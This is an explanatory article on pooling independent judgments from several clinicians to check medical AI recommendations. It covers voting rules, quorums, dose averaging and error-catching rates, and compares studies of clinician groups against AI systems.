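# Pooling Clinicians' Judgments as a Check on Medical AI Recommendations

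## What is a pooled clinical judgment, and what is it supposed to check?

A pooled clinical judgment is a single answer that combines the answers of several clinicians. Each clinician assesses the same case alone, before seeing what colleagues or a computer answered. A fixed rule then combines their answers, for instance by taking the majority's verdict or the median of the doses they chose. Researchers also call the method "collective intelligence" or the "wisdom of crowds", and it relies on the hope that different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Medical software now reads scans, suggests diagnoses and recommends doses using AI, and usually one clinician decides whether to accept its answer. Pooled judgments could have a new use here, as a separate answer to compare with the software's.

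A pooled judgment checks different things depending on what the software produces. The simplest output is a yes-or-no reading of an image. For example, a program takes a picture of a mole and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the mole is malignant, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as a yes. A lower threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it partly determines which errors the program makes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared readings of this kind with those of 157 people who judged the same 100 magnified skin images.

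A language model that reads a written case can produce a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's illness. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list in 34% to 54% of cases. Those models are now old. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that studies have often found language models to perform as well as physicians, and sometimes better.

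A clinical judgment can also be a quantity, such as units of insulin or days of antibiotics. A dose can be slightly or dangerously off, and two different doses can both be acceptable, so "wrong" is harder to define than it is for a mole diagnosis. The evidence on treatment length also comes from clinicians working without AI. Krockow, Kurvers and colleagues (2020) pooled the lengths of antibiotic treatment that 787 specialists recommended for 15 invented patients in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers*.

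### One clinician and an adviser

When AI is used as an advisor, one clinician usually sees its recommendation and then decides. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this arrangement in three Chinese hospitals. Software proposed each patient's insulin doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed the proposals on their morning rounds. They adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the physicians checked all 760 and found problems with eight, or had mostly stopped checking. The patients' glucose control was no worse, staying in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were set by senior physicians.

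Advice can also arrive earlier. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a voice-based language model that suggests diagnoses while the doctor is still questioning the patient. Some of the systems in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) go further and deliver insulin automatically, without a clinician approving each dose.

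Once clinicians have seen an AI's advice, their answers are no longer independent of it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), a study of 86 intensive-care doctors, the fluid doses prescribed by doctors who saw an AI's suggestion differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed for the same patients by doctors who didn't see it. This influence helps when the advice is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 readings of ear images and corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's reading. They also changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, but the AI had agreed with the right answer in 33 of those cases, so bad advice can explain at most 13.

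Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which very experienced mammogram readers fell from 82.3% correct to 45.5% when a suggestion presented as an AI's was wrong. In this arrangement, the clinician is the only safeguard against the AI's errors, and those errors can make the clinician's own judgment less accurate.

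### Pooling, and what it leaves out

Pooling keeps the judgments separate until a rule combines them. For a yes-or-no reading, the rule can be a majority vote. For a number, it can be the median. If five prescribers choose courses of 5, 7, 7, 8 and 21 days, the median is 7 days, while the one long course raises the mean to 9.6. When each doctor names a single diagnosis, the rule can be to take the most common one, as Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) did in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*.

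Ranked lists take slightly more work to pool. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) gave the first diagnosis on each doctor's list a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then added up the weights for each diagnosis. For example, if three doctors assess a breathless patient, one might list pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, another pneumonia and then heart failure, and the third only pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, pulmonary embolism 1 and heart failure 1/2, so the pooled list ranks them in that order.

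Clinicians in hospitals already judge cases together, but mostly by talking. At a case conference doctors discuss a patient until they reach a view, and at a tumour board specialists from different disciplines do the same for a patient with cancer. A colleague who gives an informal opinion usually hears about the case from a doctor who already has a theory. Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019), in *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, found 15 studies of group judgment in complex cases. Eight examined discussion, six examined answers given separately and then combined, and one compared the two.

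Discussion lets a doctor share something that the others need to know, but this does not always happen. In several of the experiments that Radcliffe and colleagues reviewed, teams talked mostly about facts that every member already had, and they diagnosed better when they shared more of what only one member knew. Rank is another difficulty, according to Krockow and colleagues, because junior staff may hold back in front of seniors. Pooling avoids the pressure of rank, but because the members do not talk to each other, nobody can point out a laboratory result that everyone else overlooked. A committee of any size is not a pool in the sense used here if it reads the AI's recommendation before voting.

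### Keeping score

A study needs a reference standard, meaning whatever it counts as the right answer, to judge whether anyone is right. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for an error-free method. The reference standard for a mole may be a biopsy. Zöller and colleagues used the case author's diagnosis, which an expert panel had vetted, for their written cases. Krockow and colleagues used the five to seven days of antibiotics that published guidelines recommend for an adult with uncomplicated pneumonia treated outside hospital.

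For drug doses, the reference standard is often only the judgment of other doctors. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) scored an insulin program against the doses that an expert panel preferred. The program's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. The senior physicians may have come closest partly because they share habits with the panel, and a pool of clinicians would have the same advantage.

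Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose biopsies show that 20 of 100 moles are melanomas. A reader who flags 18 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 90%. If they also clear 60 of the 80 harmless moles, their specificity is 75%, and they are right about 78 of the 100 moles. Someone who called every mole harmless without looking would be right about 80 of them but would miss every melanoma.

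The usual measure for ranked lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k on the list. If the patient has pneumonia and the list puts it second, the list counts as right for top-3 accuracy and wrong for top-1. The choice of k depends on how the list will be used. Top-5 accuracy may be enough for a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider, but one who means to treat the first item on the list needs top-1.

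### Three questions that tend to run together

Researchers can ask three questions about a pool of clinicians, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on the others. The first is whether the pool is more accurate than the AI. The second is whether clinicians and AI combined are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. The third is whether the pool catches the AI's errors. This is measured by the error-catching rate, which is the share of the cases the AI gets wrong in which the final decision is right.

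Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments from many fields in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation (0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with unaided people could support that second test, and results varied widely. Still, this evidence is much stronger for the claim that AI helps doctors than for the claim that doctors improve on the AI. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern with their tie-breaker procedure, in which a second person decides when the first and the AI disagree. In all six of their datasets, the procedure did better than a vote of three people but worse than the AI alone.

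Neither comparison shows what happened when the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show whether anyone rejected bad advice. Thirteen measured how often people accepted wrong advice. Some experimenters use a narrower measure that counts only people who were right before seeing the AI's mistake and stayed right afterward. The error-catching rate also counts people who were wrong at first but gave the right final answer, and it can be used for a pool that never sees the AI's advice.

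An invented example shows how much accuracy and the ability to catch errors can differ. An AI reads 100 moles and gets 90 right. The ten it gets wrong are all melanomas that it labels harmless. In one clinic, a single dermatologist sees the AI's reading before deciding. In another, five dermatologists vote without seeing it, and the majority decides.

| Who decides | Right where the AI is right (90 cases) | Right where the AI is wrong (10 cases) | Overall accuracy | Error-catching rate |
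|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| One dermatologist, advised by the AI | 89 | 2 | 91% | 20% |
| Vote of five, without the AI | 80 | 7 | 87% | 70% |

The advised dermatologist has the best accuracy in the table but misses eight melanomas. The vote is less accurate than the AI it might replace, but it misses only three. Its weakness is that it flags as suspicious ten harmless moles that the AI had classified correctly.

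Which clinic is better depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than a needless biopsy. If a needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm and a missed melanoma as c units, the advised dermatologist's mistakes total 1 + 8c and the vote's total 10 + 3c. The two are equal at c = 1.8, so anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is at least twice as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer the vote, despite its lower accuracy.

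The pooled vote would be a poor replacement for the AI, but it could still be a useful check on it. The two disagree on 17 moles, of which the vote gets ten wrong and the AI gets seven wrong. A clinic could treat each disagreement as a signal to look again, rather than let the vote decide.

Accuracy becomes a worse guide as the AI improves. Write a for the AI's accuracy, k for the share of its right answers that stay right in the final decision, and e for the error-catching rate. Then

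overall accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × e.

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, raising e from 20% to 70% adds half a percentage point to overall accuracy. Changing one in 200 of the AI's right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. If the remaining 1% of cases are tenfold overdoses, that half point matters more than any other part of the total, but it would barely be visible in a study that reports only accuracy. It would also be hard to measure e in such a study, because a thousand cases would contain only about ten AI errors. Catching seven of those ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 93%.

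Researchers can get around the shortage by planting errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and showed them drug doses that supposedly came from an AI. A third of the doses were deliberately unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior opinion. The unsafe doses were extreme, so physicians would probably miss subtler errors more often.

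They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. If those rates held on a ward where one dose in a hundred was unsafe, then out of 1,000 recommendations the physicians would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and some 287 safe ones, or roughly 35 needless stops for each useful one. Physicians who saw unsafe doses that rarely might well stop fewer of both kinds. Anyone can catch a high share of errors by rejecting a great many recommendations, so that share means little unless we also know how many correct recommendations were rejected.

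## Why are several clinicians more accurate than one, and by how much?

How much pooling helps depends on how often each clinician is right and how often they are wrong on the same cases. Both factors matter even in the smallest useful pool, a majority vote of three on a yes-or-no question.

Suppose that three dermatologists each have probability p of being right about a mole, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. The vote is right if all three are right, which has probability p³. It is also right if exactly one of them is wrong. That has probability p²(1 − p) for each of the three people who might be the one in error. Adding these up,

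probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.7, this comes to 1.470 − 0.686 = 0.784, so the vote is right about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for each voter. If p is 0.4, it comes to 0.480 − 0.128 = 0.352, so the patient would do better with one dermatologist picked at random. This happens because voting strengthens whichever answer the voters lean towards, whether it is right or wrong.

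The general version of this result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) summarises before criticising how people use it. If all the voters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows when each voter is right more than half the time, and zero when each is right less than half the time.

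### The cases that fool most people

A clinician who is right 70% of the time overall is right more often on some cases than on others, because some cases are easy and some mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each clinician has a 0.8 chance of being right on the 80% of cases that are easy, and a 0.3 chance on the 20% that are hard. The average clinician is still right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. But a majority vote is now more accurate than a single clinician only on the easy cases, and is less accurate on the hard ones.

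| Clinicians voting | Accuracy if every case is at 0.7 | Easy cases (0.8) | Hard cases (0.3) | Easy and hard mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |

Pooling nine voters raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points when every case is equally difficult, and by about half that with the mixture. A larger group would hardly help, because its accuracy can't rise much above 80%, the share of cases that are easy. For a patient with a hard case, the chance of a right answer falls from 30% to 10%, which the last column alone doesn't show. How well a pool catches an AI's errors therefore depends heavily on whether those errors fall among the easy cases or the hard ones.

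The mixture also shows where correlated errors come from. If two clinicians' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. In the mixture, both are wrong in 13%, although neither has seen the other's answer, because the same cases are hard for both. Clinicians who learned from the same textbooks, read the same incomplete notes, or heard each other's opinions will share even more errors.

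In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 screening mammograms by 101 American radiologists, or about 92 readings per mammogram. The researchers knew which women had cancer. They used a computer to draw radiologists at random into groups of up to 15 and combine each group's answers.

On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer for further tests, along with 33.6% of the women without it. Groups of five could recall 86.1% of the women with cancer at about the same rate of false alarms, or still find about 76% of the cancers and cut false alarms to 22.6%. A single reader normally has to accept more false alarms to find more cancers, but the groups did not.

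The groups still did much worse than the theorem predicts. If the radiologists' errors had been unrelated, a simple majority of five would have caught about 91% of the cancers while recalling only 21% of the healthy women. For the most part, the real groups either caught more cancers or recalled fewer healthy women, and neither improvement reached the predicted size. They fell short because some mammograms mislead most of the radiologists who read them.

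### A majority is only one possible threshold

Condorcet's theorem treats all errors alike, but a clinician can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and usually makes one of these errors more often than the other. Marshall and colleagues show that this imbalance can make a majority vote a bad rule even for voters who are right most of the time.

If nine cautious dermatologists each flag 45% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, and one mole in ten is a melanoma, each of them is right about 86% of the time. A majority vote is more accurate overall, but it catches just 38% of melanomas, fewer than one dermatologist would, because at least five of the nine have to flag a melanoma and each has only a 45% chance of doing so. The bigger the group, the more melanomas the vote misses.

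The clinic can fix this by requiring fewer votes. If it acts whenever at least three of the nine readers flag a mole, it catches 85% of melanomas, and false alarms fall from 10% to 5%. Researchers call the required share of votes a quorum. A large enough group makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reader if the quorum lies between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual detection rate, which here are 10% and 45%. A majority rule sets the quorum at 50%, which is too high for these readers.

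Wolf and colleagues set their quorum by splitting the mammograms in half at random. They estimated the radiologists' detection and false-alarm rates on one half, put the quorum midway between the two, and tested it on the other half. It was slightly more accurate overall than a plain majority. The larger benefit is that a hospital could use the same five readings with a low quorum to find more cancers, or with a high one to recall fewer healthy women. Unlike taking a majority vote, choosing a quorum requires first measuring how well the readers perform on cases whose outcome is known.

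### Choosing among many diagnoses

Most diagnoses involve choosing among more than two possibilities. Breathlessness, for example, may have dozens of possible causes, and the right one can win a vote without a majority. If 30% of doctors name the right disease and the rest split evenly among seven wrong ones, each wrong disease gets 10%, and the right one wins almost any large vote. If 30% still name the right disease but 45% agree on the same wrong one, the right one loses. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on how accurate each doctor is.

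Clinicians' accuracy on open questions is often far below 50%. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* reports that board-certified dermatologists working from images listed the right disease first only 27% of the time, and primary care physicians 14%. Whether a vote among them would do better depends on whether they give the same wrong answers.

In *Unity Is Intelligence*, Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues (2021) asked medical students, recent graduates and residents to write down what they saw in ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Between 75 and 140 people read each one. The researchers then simulated groups of 3 to 30 readers and took each group's most frequent answer. The groups were more accurate than individuals on seven of the recordings, in one case by 61 percentage points, but not on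 the other three.

On two of the other three, only about one reader in ten gave the correct answer, and a wrong answer was more popular. Larger groups chose that wrong answer more reliably. One of the two was a pattern that people recognise at once if they have seen it before, but most of the readers had trained at the same institution and probably had not seen it. The cardiology residents all got it right. When the researchers pooled only the other readers, the groups' accuracy fell towards zero.

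On another recording, only 3.5% of individuals were right, yet groups improved steadily as they grew. Part of that improvement comes from the scoring, because a reader who listed a mistaken finding alongside the correct one was marked wrong, while a group only had to rank the correct finding first. But the result also suggests that a vote can combine partial answers into one that few people gave in full, as long as their mistakes differ.

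The ECG groups did much better when they could give five answers instead of one. On all ten recordings, the group's five most frequent answers included the correct finding more often than individuals had mentioned it. Five answers is a lenient standard, and someone still has to choose among them. But the list is useful as a prompt for a second look, because it keeps a minority opinion that a vote would have discarded.

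#### Merging ranked lists

Doctors can also each give a ranked list, to be merged by the 1/rank rule, under which a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2 and so on. Suppose three doctors give these lists:

| Doctor | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | embolism |
| B | heart failure | embolism |
| C | embolism | pneumonia |

Counting only first choices gives a three-way tie. Under the 1/rank rule, embolism gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and heart failure gets 1. Embolism wins, although two of the three doctors preferred another diagnosis, because all three ranked it first or second.

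Barnett and colleagues tested this rule on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students write up cases from their own practice and diagnose one another's. The 2,069 users were mostly American, and nearly 80% were trainees or medical students. Individuals had the correct diagnosis in their top three 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine.

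The accuracy of groups of nine falls to 70.3% if only the first diagnosis on the group's list counts. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when each person contributed a single diagnosis and the group could name only one, so the gain does not come merely from giving the group a longer list than some individuals wrote.

Weighting diagnoses by rank improves accuracy, but the exact weights don't matter much. Giving second place 1/4 of a point and third place 1/9 worked just as well. Giving every listed diagnosis the same weight cut the accuracy of the group's top choice from 70.3% to 62.3%, because it ignores doctors' judgments about which diagnosis is most likely.

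#### Who counts "heart attack" as "MI"?

A computer can add up points correctly only after different names for the same diagnosis have been merged. In Barnett's study, one of the researchers, trained in internal medicine, compared the answers with the correct diagnosis by hand. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, object that this procedure gave the correct diagnosis an advantage, because it merged different names for that diagnosis but not different names for a wrong one.

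If five doctors assess a patient who has a pulmonary embolism, two might write "pulmonary embolism" and "PE", while three write "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI". The true count is three to two for a heart attack. But if only the names for the correct diagnosis are merged, embolism wins with two votes, because each name for a heart attack is counted separately and gets one. Merging answers this way is also impossible with a real patient, because nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance.

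Kurvers and colleagues replaced the human scorer with software that looks up each answer in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms and their synonyms. The software processes every answer the same way, without using information about which is correct. They could match the correct diagnosis exactly to a catalogue entry in 1,333 of the 1,572 cases. In those cases, the correct diagnosis was among the first three for 46% of individuals and 76% of groups of ten.

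The criticism doesn't eliminate the benefit of pooling. If anything, the benefit looks larger, at 30 points compared with Barnett's 23, but I wouldn't read much into the difference because the software is strict.

The software marks "sleep apnea" as wrong when the answer is "obstructive sleep apnea", and it discards the 13% of answers that it can't match. When it discards an individual's good answer, that person has nothing left to score, but a group usually has another member who worded the answer differently. The two teams' results also aren't independent evidence, because both teams started from the same cases and users.

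#### General practitioners, with and without software

Blanchard and colleagues pooled the answers from two earlier experiments with British general practitioners (GPs). In one, 260 GPs worked through nine written cases online and could ask for more information. In the other, 30 GPs questioned actors who played 12 patients. Some of the GPs had a decision support system, a program that suggests diagnoses as soon as the doctor enters the patient's complaint.

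Unaided GPs were right 63% of the time on the nine written cases, and taking the most common diagnosis improved accuracy in eight of them. On the 12 cases played by actors, unaided GPs were right only 48% of the time, and taking the most common diagnosis reduced accuracy in five. The cases where accuracy fell were generally the difficult ones, as expected from the arithmetic of voting.

On the written cases, three unaided GPs did about as well as one GP who saw the program's list early, and larger groups did better. With the actors, a single GP with the list did better than even a group of nine without it. In both experiments, pools of GPs who had all seen the list early were the most accurate, but they could not serve as a separate check on the program. With the actors, the list raised individual accuracy from 48% to 57%, and the number of cases that pooling made worse fell from five to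 two.

### Should some clinicians count for more?

Pooling can be a mistake when one clinician is much better than the others. If three clinicians are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority is right 79% of the time. That is better than their average of 70%, but worse than the best clinician alone. If their accuracies are instead 80%, 75% and 70%, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone.

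In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and several co-authors studied more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, groups outperformed their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. This held for groups of different sizes, and whether the group followed the majority or its most confident member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same result for X-rays and magnetic resonance images of the spine.

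A group can give its more accurate members' votes more weight. Wolf and colleagues weighted each radiologist's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the radiologist's accuracy. If three clinicians have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best clinician outvotes the other two together. If the accuracies are 80%, 75% and 70%, the weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85, so any two clinicians can overrule the third. On the mammograms, weighted voting did slightly better than an unweighted quorum.

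Those weights require a record of each clinician's past accuracy, which few hospitals have. Experience and specialty are poor substitutes. Blanchard and colleagues found that following the most experienced GP made groups less accurate than the average individual, because GPs with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate. In Barnett's data, specialists were right 66.3% of the time on cases in their own field, only slightly more often than other users, at 63.9%. Two non-specialists together reached 77.7%.

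Confidence predicts accuracy less consistently. It predicted accuracy in the ECG experiment, where weighting votes by confidence worked best overall. Among the GPs, it predicted accuracy on the written cases but not with the actors. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, pooled 1,710 diagnoses by 285 medical students and found that following the most confident member worked best in groups of four or fewer. In larger groups, choosing the most common diagnosis worked better, and with five students it raised accuracy by 22 points. An unweighted vote seems a sensible default for a hospital that doesn't know how accurate its clinicians have been, since it doesn't give confident clinicians more weight.

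### Averaging a number

For a dose or a duration, the pool can take an average instead of a vote. The benefit then follows from a short piece of algebra. Write t for the right answer, xᵢ for each clinician's answer and m for the mean of those answers. Each clinician's error splits into two parts, (xᵢ − t) = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t). Square both sides and average over the clinicians. The cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what remains rearranges to

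(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the clinicians' average answer equals their average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Variance can't be negative, so by this measure the average answer is never less accurate than the clinicians are on average, and the more they disagree, the more it improves on their average accuracy.

Suppose the right insulin dose is 20 units and three clinicians propose 14, 18 and 25. Their errors are −6, −2 and 5, and the average squared error is 21.7. The mean of their doses is 19, and their average squared distance from that mean is 20.7. The difference between the two averages is 1, which is the squared error of the mean dose.

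Now suppose that all three come from a hospital where everyone prescribes 10 units more, so they propose 24, 28 and 35. The spread is still 20.7, but the average squared error rises to 101.7. The difference is 81, which is the squared error of the pooled dose, since 29 is 9 units too high. Averaging removes as much error as before but does not reduce the shared bias. The median would not help either, since it also moves up by 10. Shared bias is the main worry about pooling prescribers' judgments, because prescribers may share a habit such as giving antibiotics for too long.

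Squared error also gives the same penalty to a dose that is too high as to one that is too low by the same amount. That is wrong for insulin, because too much can make a patient's blood sugar dangerously low within hours.

The same algebra shows why the first few colleagues help most. Suppose each clinician's error consists of a shared bias b and a personal part that varies from one clinician to the next with standard deviation σ. If the personal parts are unrelated, the expected squared error of the average of n clinicians is

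b² + σ²/n.

If clinicians share a bias of 3 units and their personal errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 6, the expected squared error is 45 for one clinician, 21 for the average of three and 13 for the average of nine. It can never fall below 9, the square of the shared bias. If the personal errors on any given patient have a correlation of 0.25, the expected squared error rises to 27 for three clinicians and 21 for nine, and the minimum rises to 18.

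### How many clinicians, and how far to trust the figures

Gains in accuracy flatten in much the same way in diagnostic studies. In Barnett's data, one person achieved 62.5% accuracy. Adding a second person raised this by 12.5 points, adding the next three raised it by 5.3, and adding four more raised it by another 5.3. Wolf and colleagues found that gains levelled off at around nine radiologists. On some of the ECGs, groups were still improving beyond ten readers, but those readers were mostly students and young doctors. A hospital is also unlikely to ask 30 people about one recording.

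Two to five clinicians would provide most of the benefit of pooling, and many cases need fewer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists could read each mammogram first, with a larger pool deciding only when they disagree. This would save a good deal of time, but it wouldn't catch errors when both radiologists make the same mistake.

All these figures come from simulated groups. The researchers collected answers from individuals and combined them into groups afterwards, which is easy and allows thousands of combinations but doesn't add any patients. Ronzio and colleagues report a gain of 61.3 points on one ECG, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.9 to 61.8. That precision applies only to how groups drawn from their readers would do on that ECG. With only ten ECGs in the study, nobody can estimate nearly as precisely how groups would do on a new one.

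Random groups are also likely to be more varied than real ones. Barnett's users came from the United States and 46 other countries. Five colleagues from one department have often trained together and follow the same local habits, so their errors probably overlap more. A hospital that pools their judgments should therefore expect a smaller gain in accuracy.

The cases are also unusual. On the Human Diagnosis Project, an expert panel vets them and users can flag unclear ones for removal, which may exclude some of the hardest and rarest. Radcliffe and colleagues found that seven of the 15 studies they reviewed used simulated patients. Accuracy is also not the same as benefit to a patient. These studies count wrong diagnoses equally, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that a doctor who mistakes a pulmonary embolism for a heart attack may still give a drug that dissolves the clot, while one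 who mistakes it for pneumonia will give antibiotics.

A written case also contains only what somebody thought to write down. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a GP could send a description of the patient to two or more others for their opinions. If that GP forgot to ask about a recent long flight, none of the others will know about it, and they may all miss an embolism.

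## When is a group of clinicians more accurate than the AI?

A program that classifies photographs of moles has beaten groups of up to 15 dermatologists. Berger and colleagues trained it on more than 58,000 skin images and checked that these included none of the test images. They tested it on 100 magnified images of moles and 100 taken with ordinary cameras. Each set included 20 melanomas, and the correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

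The researchers compared a vote of three dermatologists with the tie-breaker procedure, which replaces one of the three with the AI. The procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate on the magnified images and 8.5 points more accurate on the others. It was also more accurate than votes of 15 dermatologists, but less accurate than the AI alone.

The AI had an advantage over the dermatologists because the researchers chose its threshold using the test images. They tried every useful threshold and kept the one at which the tie-breaker procedure was most accurate. This threshold may do well on those 100 moles partly by luck. To test for this, the researchers split each set into five parts, chose the threshold on four and measured accuracy on the fifth. They repeated this 1,000 times with different splits, and the differences in accuracy between the AI, the procedure and the human vote stayed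 about the same. A clinic with different cameras or patients would still have to check the threshold on its own images.

The dermatologists voted by simple majority, without a tuned quorum, and overall accuracy penalises those who prefer to be cautious. These two factors may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because in both sets the tie-breaker procedure had at least one threshold at which it found more melanomas than the vote of three and raised fewer false alarms. The AI alone offered better combinations of melanomas found and false alarms than the procedure did.

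The earlier example of easy and hard cases suggests why even 15 dermatologists couldn't match the AI. In that example, the accuracy of the vote levelled off at about 80% as the group grew, so an AI that is right 85% of the time would beat a group of any size. If the clinicians' errors were unrelated, nine of them would be enough to beat it.

### Where groups have done better

Groups have been more accurate than AI on other tasks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs an Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in which readers diagnose a patient from a picture and a short description. On 100 of its eye cases, the average reader was right 50.4% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of six models in a comparison that researchers presented in October 2025, was right 72% of the time. The readers' most popular answer was right in 93% of cases. Such a large gain over the average reader suggests that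 the wrong answers were spread across the other options.

No hospital could consult a crowd of that size about a patient, and the models tested are now old. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage*, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly diagnosed between 80% and 87.5% of 40 written cases of eye emergencies. The study used different cases and didn't test doctors on them, so it doesn't show how newer models would do on the quiz, but they would probably narrow the crowd's 21-point lead.

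*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.1. The researchers filmed psychiatric interviews in which a performer played three patients: one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. They recruited 108 practising clinicians, most of them early in their careers, from three German hospitals, and between 39 and 53 watched each film. The clinicians judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess from the interview. GPT-5.1 did the same from written transcripts.

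Across 300 ratings, the clinicians' most common answer matched an expert panel's 77% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1 and 68% for the average clinician. The pooled clinicians were more accurate than GPT-5.1 even though the researchers had picked that model as the best of ten on the same interviews.

Much of the group's lead seems to have come from seeing the patient. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as restlessness, have to be observed, and GPT-5.1 had only a transcript. Those nine account for about 22 of its 84 errors, leaving about 62 on the rest. The average clinician did better on the nine than on the rest, so most of the group's 69 errors were probably also on the other symptoms. The group and the AI may have been about equally accurate on symptoms that a transcript can convey.

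### Predicting how long patients will live

Some predictions can be checked against what later happens. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) followed patients with incurable cancer at 27 British palliative care services. A doctor and a nurse each estimated whether a patient would live for days (less than two weeks), weeks (up to eight) or months. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer, so the joint answer pooled separate judgments only for patients on whom they agreed at once. A statistical model made the same prediction from the patient's pulse, general condition, symptoms and blood results.

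Among 1,484 patients, the model was correct for 910 and the doctor and nurse together for 914, or about 61% each. The study was designed to detect a difference of five percentage points, so the tie is fairly convincing. In the earlier study that produced the model, it was more accurate than the doctors alone and the nurses alone, but not significantly more accurate than their joint estimates.

A second version of the model, which didn't use blood results, was less accurate than the doctor and nurse. Both versions are fixed equations with about a dozen inputs or fewer, far simpler than current AI. We therefore can't infer from the tie how a pair of clinicians would compare with a modern system that has the patient's full record.

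### Current models have mostly faced individuals

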